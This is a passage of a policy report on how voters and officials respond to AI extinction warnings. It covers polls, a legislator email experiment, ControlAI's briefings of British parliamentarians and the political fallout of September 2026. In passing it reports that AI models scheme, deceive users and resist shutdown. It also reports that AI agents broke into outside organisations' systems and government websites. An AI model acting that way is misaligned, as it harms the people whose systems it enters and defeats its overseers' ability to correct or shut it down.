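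News organisations also use flattering words for caution in their polls. In Fox News' poll, 8 in 10 voters chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" than to stay ahead of the world. Few people want to tell a pollster they oppose care or responsibility. The majority for caution is probably real, since sponsors with different interests all find one. But Politico's 48% to 31% is a better guide to its size because the question gave a reason for each side.

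Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, paid for a poll of 2,257 likely voters in December 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) gives the results. In the poll, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, but a statement that argues only one side usually draws extra agreement. In the same poll, 61% of Democrats said they would be less inclined to vote for one of their own party's representatives who had supported blocking state AI laws. Answers of this kind overstate the electoral danger, because voters in a real election would also consider the member's other positions and the opponent.

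The definition a poll gives can also influence the answers. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control. The definition is fair, but most voters had probably not thought about the subject in those terms before.

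### What has changed since 2023

Soon after the one-sentence extinction statement appeared in 2023, Rethink Priorities found that more Americans agreed with it than disagreed. In 2025 Eichen and colleagues found that 56% thought AI would threaten humanity's future, compared with 61% in a poll the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023. The two polls used different methods, so the difference is not good evidence that concern fell, but it gives no sign that concern rose either.

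As early as 2023, 72% of voters wanted slower AI development and 8% wanted it faster, according to a poll for the AI Policy Institute reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

In Fox News' polls, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years, to 63% in December 2025. It rose by 13 points among voters under 30.

An effect of the September 2026 warnings is harder to find. The share of people in Reuters/Ipsos polls who thought AI had a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a change of almost 4 points. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. Neither question was about extinction, so the warnings may have changed what people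 fear without changing how they feel about AI overall.

### What voters did in November

Pew asked registered voters in the autumn whether each of 16 issues was very important to their vote. AI came eleventh, at 44%, compared with 84% for the economy. Even 44% overstates AI's importance to voters, because they could call as many issues "very important" as they liked. Pew's percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that answer for about eight of the 16 issues.

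Polls that ask voters for a single top issue give a very different figure. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. On 3 November, a majority of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be true, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses both figures and notes that 3% is far more than in 2024. It adds that many people dislike data centres because they fear higher electricity bills, a concern that a pollster would record under the cost of living.

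Even a small group of voters can matter in a close race. If 3% of voters choose a candidate based on one issue and split four to one, they change the margin between the candidates by 1.8 points.

Voters also sided against data centres in almost all of 41 ballot measures, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. The issue's effect on candidates is less certain. The campaign group Climate Power publicised an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine *Reason* suggests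 that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to campaign on.

The AI issue that moved votes was data centres near people's homes, so officials should not treat those votes as being about extinction. When survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain in their own words why they opposed a local data centre, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility bills, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). A New York Times and Siena poll in September found a similar order, with water and the environment at 32% and general distrust or dislike of AI at 18%, as TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports.

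### What extinction concern adds

Polls can put an upper limit on how much support for AI rules depends on fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival. Even if everyone who was concerned supported the standards, the other 13 points of support must have come from the 27% who were unconcerned or had no opinion, so at least 48% of that group supported them. In the Ipsos poll, 54% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 24% saw a high risk of extinction. More than half of the Republicans who wanted more regulation therefore wanted it for some other reason or because they worried about a smaller risk of extinction.

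Most voters already support requiring independent testing, so a politician can argue for it by citing hacking, jobs or distrust of companies. In the CBS News poll, people who feared for jobs were more likely to want restrictions. An extinction warning can add little to 86% support, and with Republicans she risks tying a popular rule to a danger that three-quarters of them do not rate as high.

The extinction framing has more room to raise support for measures that divide the public, such as a long pause, or to move AI up voters' list of priorities, but polls have not shown that it does either. In the summer poll mentioned earlier, most of the voters who thought extinction likely did not put AI among their top two issues. A pollster could learn more by comparing people who see a high risk of extinction with people who don't but who match them in party, age and general worry about AI, and asking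 both groups whether they would accept a pause with drawbacks such as higher prices or a Chinese lead. If the answers matched, concern about extinction would not be adding to support for a pause.

The source of a warning may matter as much as its content. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of the end of humanity believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans seem to think these executives are sincere about the danger but unfit to manage it. A politician asking the public to support a rule therefore has reason to cite independent testers rather than AI executives.

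## What officials do when they are briefed

Officials' reactions to warnings are harder to study than voters', because most briefings are private and few legislators answer surveys. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that recorded which emails American legislators responded to. People who brief politicians have written more about how officials react to the word "extinction", but they were also trying to win support.

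### An experiment with state legislators

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only some background on the think tank. They also randomly varied whether it emphasised technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. One story was about Robert Williams, an American whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

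Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% and emails with stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, the figures would be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories. Schiff and Schiff considered the gap small enough to judge the two approaches equally effective.

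The ethical theme drew as much engagement as the competitive one, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party. Offices in legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

Schiff and Schiff did not compare the extinction framing with the capability-based one. Their stories were about things that had already happened, so the results do not show how legislators would respond to warnings about a catastrophe that has not happened. They also sent the emails a year before ChatGPT's release, when legislators had heard much less about AI. A click shows only a moment's attention, perhaps from an assistant, and not whether anyone trusted the sender.

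Experiments on other subjects suggest that it matters whose story is told. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports that when researchers emailed legislators about substance use, the legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often if the sender described their own experience. Telling someone else's story did not help and sometimes reduced engagement. If the same is true of AI, a researcher who has left a company may get more attention by describing what she saw there than a campaigner would by retelling it.

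Getting officials' attention may not change their minds. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, all of which found that lobbying had no effect.

### What officials have told researchers

Surveys of officials cover more subjects than the email experiment, but none shows what effect a particular warning had. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Between 2025 and 2050, 83% expected AI to lead to more surveillance, 69% to more misinformation and 59% to more political polarisation. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers.

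These officials became much more worried between the two surveys. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023 the figures were 22% and 55%. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out others. The second survey ran in May and June 2023, just after Hinton left Google. During those weeks, Altman testified to the Senate and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Some officials probably answered before the statement and some after, so comparing their answers by date could roughly test its effect.

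Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Some may therefore need to learn what a language model is before an adviser gives them a probability of extinction or the results of a hacking test.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey that asked state legislators whom they would listen to about AI's ethical and social effects. The survey ran from late 2021 to early 2022, also before ChatGPT, and 129 offices responded, about 2% of those invited. Legislators in both parties ranked academics second on average among seven possible sources of advice. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Both academics and company heads signed the 2023 statement, which may have helped it appeal to both parties.

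In the same survey, 73% (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern and that innovators should take them more seriously. The parties disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to lighter oversight or self-regulation.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators argued over particular bills. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. A lawyer representing the state's criminal defence attorneys called this "a theoretical potential problem" and said unfair bail was a real one. The bill's sponsor then stressed a different complaint, that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed the requirement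 to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

This case suggests that legislators find it easier to agree on a problem they can inspect than on one that opponents can call speculative. However, the original argument was about race, which divides the parties on many subjects, so the main difficulty may not have been that the argument was speculative. In partial support of broad warnings, Jacobson and colleagues suggest that leaving a problem loosely defined can help start regulation, because legislators have less to disagree about, even if it makes the resulting law harder to carry out.

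### Extinction briefings in the British Parliament

The largest set of extinction briefings on record comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, briefed more than 70 of them between late 2024 and May 2025, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that she had held 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians in person. Of these briefings, 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

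She opens by quoting the 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. If she began by saying herself that AI might cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she thinks she lacks the authority to answer convincingly on her own. Parliamentarians scan the names, and some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She waits until then to explain why the signatories are worried.

Her briefings also include capability evidence. She cites a 2024 study in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that advanced models can scheme. She reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that models that deceive users or resist being shut down were not programmed to do so. The briefings therefore cannot show how officials respond to an extinction warning on its own.

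Most parliamentarians she met knew little about AI beyond using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One member of staff told her that it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Several objections came up in the meetings:

- Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez replied that Hinton, Bengio and former employees had given the same warning.
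- One thought that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.
- Others doubted that governments could control powerful AI when they had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

Another parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Research on fear appeals would predict this response to a threat with no remedy. She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

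After a briefing, the main next step for officials is to support a public statement. Parliamentary staff and MPs who saw an early version wrongly predicted, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, according to ControlAI.

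The statement's wording commits supporters to less than it seems to. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, which is true whether or not the supporter agrees with them. It directly asserts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A parliamentarian who thinks extinction very unlikely could support all of this. Early supporters still risked looking eccentric, but their signatures do not show what they believe about extinction.

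About one in three of the parliamentarians in the first report signed. By May 2026, according to lgonza, the rate was about 48.5% among those who had not already signed before their meeting. ControlAI's statement did not become milder, so the rise probably had more to do with the growing list of supporters and events outside Parliament. García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and constituents were writing to more MPs. She also says the spread of sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate.

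Some people signed without a briefing. If all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with people who had not yet signed, a 48.5% signing rate would account for about 78 signatures, leaving around 47 from elsewhere. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, so many of the rest probably came through colleagues.

The campaign also led to activity in Parliament. Members of the House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In March a cross-party group of MPs, led by Labour's Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which defines an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of serious damage to infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It mentions superintelligence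 only where it requires a report on what might cause such an emergency.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Sobel also introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence. The law firm notes that private members' bills, which individual members of Parliament introduce, very rarely become law.

These steps show that the extinction framing won attention and probably some credibility, since an MP who lets a campaign group draft his bill trusts it a good deal. None of the steps counts as action yet, and the campaign moved closer to legislation partly by using the language of national security. *Fortune* reported that politicians in London increasingly see AI as a national security threat, with Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, leading the effort through ControlAI (*Should AI be formally recognized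 as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed, 2026).

### Meetings with American officials

American accounts come mostly from meetings with congressional staff. A researcher working with the Center for AI Safety held between 50 and 70 such meetings in May and June 2023. Under the name Orpheus, he describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue with hath.

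He began by asking whether the staff had questions. Usually they wanted him to speak first, so he introduced the Center and said that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. After the Center published the extinction statement, which he had helped draft, he mentioned that too. He included loss of control in a longer list of dangers but rarely emphasised it, which he later regretted.

Staff asked about extinction, deepfakes, and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether he had a draft bill. Few dismissed extinction as science fiction, though he had expected them to, and some said they were already worried. Most of the worried staff were glad someone else was working on the problem and did not plan to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was considering AI legislation. In a minority of cases, staff sent him further questions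 or introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way. He counted about four staff who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a law.

Other advocates seem to have noticed the demand for draft laws. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* is an interview with two people from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, who had met more than 50 congressional staff and were drafting a model bill. By 2026 some briefers were handing out both kinds of warning together. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres offers a four-page document for congressional offices. It contains the extinction statement, quotations from company heads, recent milestones in AI capabilities, documented incidents of misbehaviour and a policy proposal based on existing national security powers.

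CivAI, a non-profit, takes a more purely capability-based approach by showing officials what AI can do. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, it has presented its demonstrations to staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a group of state lawmakers studying AI regulation. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, passed one on to election officials in all 15 Arizona counties. He could use it immediately for training, whereas a congressional aide who worried about extinction usually had no obvious next task. But training election staff is a much smaller job than writing a national law.

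### How much the briefers' accounts can show

These accounts come from people who wanted officials to take extinction risk seriously and were encouraging others to do the same work. lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, acknowledge the conflict of interest and allowed ControlAI to comment on a draft. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it gained supporters unusually fast for its size, at about 94 a year. But the other campaigns were about subjects such as climate change and European Union membership, and they asked politicians for different commitments, so the comparison cannot show whether the extinction framing worked better than another message about AI would have.

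Officials also chose whether to attend. García Martínez first approached parliamentarians with an interest in AI, then contacted others without an introduction. People who thought the subject absurd could ignore her emails, so 48.5% is not the rate to expect from Parliament as a whole. Those who attended may have been too polite to object. García Martínez and Orpheus both warn that officials will not say a meeting was a waste of time, and both prefer to judge by what officials do afterwards.

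The signatures and the amendment are the most useful evidence in these accounts because outsiders can check them. They disprove the prediction that no politician would associate themselves with the word "extinction". The accounts of what officials found persuasive are weaker, since they depend on the memory of the person who briefed them. We also don't hear from officials who trusted the speaker less after a briefing, though Orpheus notes that one prominent person in AI governance had told him not to go to Washington at all.

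It is also unknown how a capability-based briefing would have done with the same people. Officials hear competing messages from the AI industry, and lgonza counts more than 530 documented meetings on AI policy between the industry and British ministers over roughly the same period. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They might have found a talk on tests of AI's hacking abilities just as refreshing.

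### An experiment that would compare the two framings

No published experiment seems to have given some officials an extinction warning and others a capability-based one. Researchers could adapt Schiff and Schiff's design by emailing all state legislators and randomly assigning each office to one of three messages. The control group would get only background on the sender. The second group would read the 2023 statement and the median estimate from the latest AI Impacts survey, along with the exact question the surveyed researchers answered. The third would read a recent AISI test result, including the number of runs and what the test did not show. The two warnings would be the same length and make the same request, such as a meeting about independent testing of new models.

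Clicks and meeting requests would measure attention. To measure credibility, the sender could email the same offices three months later about an unrelated AI problem, such as benefit fraud, and count the responses. If the offices that received the extinction warning responded more than the others at first but less the second time, the warning would have gained attention but reduced trust. Researchers could also track which legislators later sponsor bills on AI testing, though there might be too few to compare.

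Dividing about 7,355 state legislators into three groups would put roughly 2,450 in each. If 5% of the control group responded, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a warning that raised the response rate to about 6.9%. It could not detect a small difference between the two warnings, such as 6.4% versus 6.7%, which would require more than 100,000 offices in each group.

Legislators also talk to one another, and ControlAI's supporters recruited colleagues, so an email about extinction could influence people in the other groups. Sending the same version to everyone in a chamber would reduce this problem, but offices in the same chamber tend to behave alike, so each would add less information. With a correlation of just 0.01 within chambers, the 7,355 offices would provide as much information as about 4,200 independent ones, and the smallest detectable rise would grow from about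 1.9 percentage points to about 2.5.

A test with face-to-face briefings would better reflect how officials decide whom to trust. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) provides a precedent, using field experiments to study how staff briefings affect legislators' positions. But a test comparing two kinds of briefing would need far more meetings than any campaign has held. If 40% of officials signed a statement after one kind and 50% after the other, researchers would need about 385 briefings of each kind to detect the difference reliably. The total of 770 is more than the number of MPs in the House of Commons. With 140 briefings split evenly, researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 23 percentage points or more.

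ControlAI could still learn something by tossing a coin before each meeting to decide whether to open with the extinction statement or a test result. Its staff also brief lawmakers in the United States and Canada, where one person met 100 of them in about nine months, so it could combine results across countries. It may not want to, because García Martínez treats the extinction message as a matter of principle and says she would need much more evidence to change it than to change a minor point. A university team with no stake in either message would be better able to run the test, provided its briefers could honestly defend both.

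## The extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. No earlier extinction warning seems to have drawn public responses from so many officials. The case is hard to interpret because Coxon was an insider, his warning followed real incidents, and an election was eight weeks away.

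### A week of warnings

Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the computers of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving. He did not give a probability of extinction. His central claim was about what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger estimated the probability at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

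Researchers who had already left the companies also gave warnings. Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic, told NBC that he feared AI would advance too quickly for people to respond. Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that nobody was there to save the public, according to Infostart's *Már a szakértők is borúlátón tekintenek az AI-ra* (2026).

On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Amodei was asking for less than his former employee Coxon, who wanted a pause, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

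Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. The speakers he announced were Geoffrey Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and independent researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that none of the big AI companies had a speaker on the list. Axios had reported the plan on 9 September, a day after Coxon's post, so Sanders had probably started arranging the briefing before the post. The speakers combined the two framings. Hinton and Tegmark are known for warning about AI that people cannot control, while Cotra could describe what particular systems had done.

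### Members of Congress who wanted to act

Most of the lawmakers calling for action were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, for a special session on AI. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes both.

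Several members of Congress used the moment to promote bills they already had. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was pushing a bill to make developers include a "kill switch" that lets people shut an AI system down. He called Coxon's post the 739th piece of evidence that Congress should pass it. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

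Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, would have been the most important convert, but he was already negotiating a bill on "catastrophic risks" with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. The day after Coxon's post, Cruz said on the television programme *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it very worrying. Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea* relates that he also recalled asking Musk, on Cruz's podcast a year earlier, how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and his shock when Musk answered 10% to 20%. That he could repeat the figure a year later is a small sign that such numbers stay with politicians.

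Thune also saw a need for rules, saying of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

House leaders showed less urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to spend some of them on a bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority. Joe Morelle of New York said that AI should be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress".

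### Officials who distrusted the speakers

Asked about Coxon, an anonymous Democratic ranking member (the senior member of the minority party on a congressional committee) told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and added that a person who brings such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility".

The trust model described earlier predicts this reaction from a listener who starts out thinking extinction very unlikely. The word "usually" also suggests that the lawmaker was describing several such conversations. However, the lawmaker also thought that Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported a select committee, a temporary panel to study the subject, because it would "do that work for me" and spare the lawmaker's own staff. A warning that damaged the speaker's credibility had therefore not stopped the lawmaker from favouring more attention to AI, although the lawmaker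 may have held that view already.

Others questioned the companies' motives. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund, in two donations, and some lawmakers thought it was using safety concerns to shut out competitors, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". On 5 October, shortly before Anthropic went public, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach", according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026).

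There is some evidence for both suspicions. The second $20 million donation arrived in late July, so Anthropic was already paying to influence AI policy before Coxon resigned. The share sale on 19 November raised a record $81 billion, so frightening warnings did not put investors off. But Anthropic had also warned investors about existential risks in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a share offering. Companies list remote dangers there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of sincerity and an odd place for publicity. None of this explains why Coxon spoke out at a financial loss.

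Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the argument critics had made in 2023 that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In an interview with the Associated Press, she gave the example of military AI systems that already kill people. One present-day complaint did stay on the agenda in Congress, where the bill that Johnson scheduled for the week after Coxon's post was about data centres.

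Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings altogether, telling a defence conference that they amounted to fear of data centres and of change, presented in well-written tweets. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and the Pentagon was moving its classified work to other companies' systems. It is therefore unclear whether Michael would have dismissed the same message from a source the Pentagon was not fighting in court.

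### "The Hoax Buster"

On 10 September President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was more worried about losing to China. Four days later he called the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called himself the "Hoax Buster". *"I am the Hoax Buster": Trump's war on AI doomers gets personal* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump grouped the warnings with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

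David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the election and to competition from freely available AI models.

The ranking member had considered the prediction and found it implausible, whereas Trump had long opposed regulating AI and so had a reason to reject any warning that seemed to call for it, including one about hacking. A more carefully worded message might have kept the ranking member's trust, but there is little reason to think it would have persuaded Trump.

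His "hoax" charge did not keep the people he accused out of the White House, either. Amodei was among the executives who had lunch there with Trump on 29 September.

### Other governments

The American government also asked the G20 in September not to respond with heavy regulation, according to Infostart. That request conflicts with Andy Burnham's plan for a G20 compact on AI safety.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. The briefing was a sign that the warnings had won attention beyond Washington. The council can adopt binding resolutions, but the United States can veto them as a permanent member, so a president who called the danger a hoax could have blocked any binding decision on AI.

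The most concrete international step came during Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, when the two countries agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI* quotes Trump playing down any further cooperation: "Why would I want to do anything?" Such a channel could be useful in a loss of control, but governments can justify it by pointing to things that have already gone wrong. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents tried to get into an Australian government website and had accessed the sites of three American federal agencies.

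Burnham's warning to MPs on 30 November belongs to the same period, but he relied on the letter from AISI's directors, not on Coxon.

### The bills

On 10 September, Senate negotiators seemed close to an agreement. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Their draft would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (a "duty of care") and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

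A day later the talks were in trouble over how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had objected publicly on X. By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

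John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. His bill would have left the companies in control of the switch. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably during the lame-duck session too. Kill switches were still only proposals on 18 November, when the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed AI legislation in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

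Democrats made more proposals before the election. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in the Senate, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Cantwell published her own framework for "catastrophic" risks on the same day that a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

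| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Cruz, Thune, Klobuchar | Duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models, override of state laws | Talks at a standstill, 29 September |
| Kill-switch bills | Kennedy in the Senate, Lieu and Moran in the House | Require a way to shut AI systems down | Still proposals, 18 November |
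| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, with Casar in the House | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until safety rules exist | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | In Trahan's new version, wider incident reporting and audits of AI that helps build AI | Trahan rewriting it, Obernolte not yet signed on |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Shelley Moore Capito (Republican) and others | Change federal permitting and protect customers from data centres' energy costs | Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, 9 November |

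Of the legislation in the table, only Sanders's bill would be hard to justify without the extinction framing. A duty of care, incident reports and audits make sense to someone who worries about hacking. The bill that had moved furthest deals with electricity costs and permits, which many voters had also complained about.

Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Obernolte said in November that House Republicans hoped to pass one of them, an AI bill from the summer, before that date. It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, into law and give it $100 million a year, about ten times its present budget, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would count as action if Congress passed it and provided the money.

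### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with companies that NDTV Profit listed as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the title does not refer to superintelligence in the sense used by people who fear extinction. The companies promised internal safety controls, independent outside audits and reviews by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella*, the companies' document acknowledges that governments might later turn the measures into law.

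The accord does not count as action in this report's sense, because a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Still, it is surprising that the president endorsed outside audits two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. The voters' mood, the companies' own wishes and a run of embarrassing incidents could each explain his endorsement. The day before the signing, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests.

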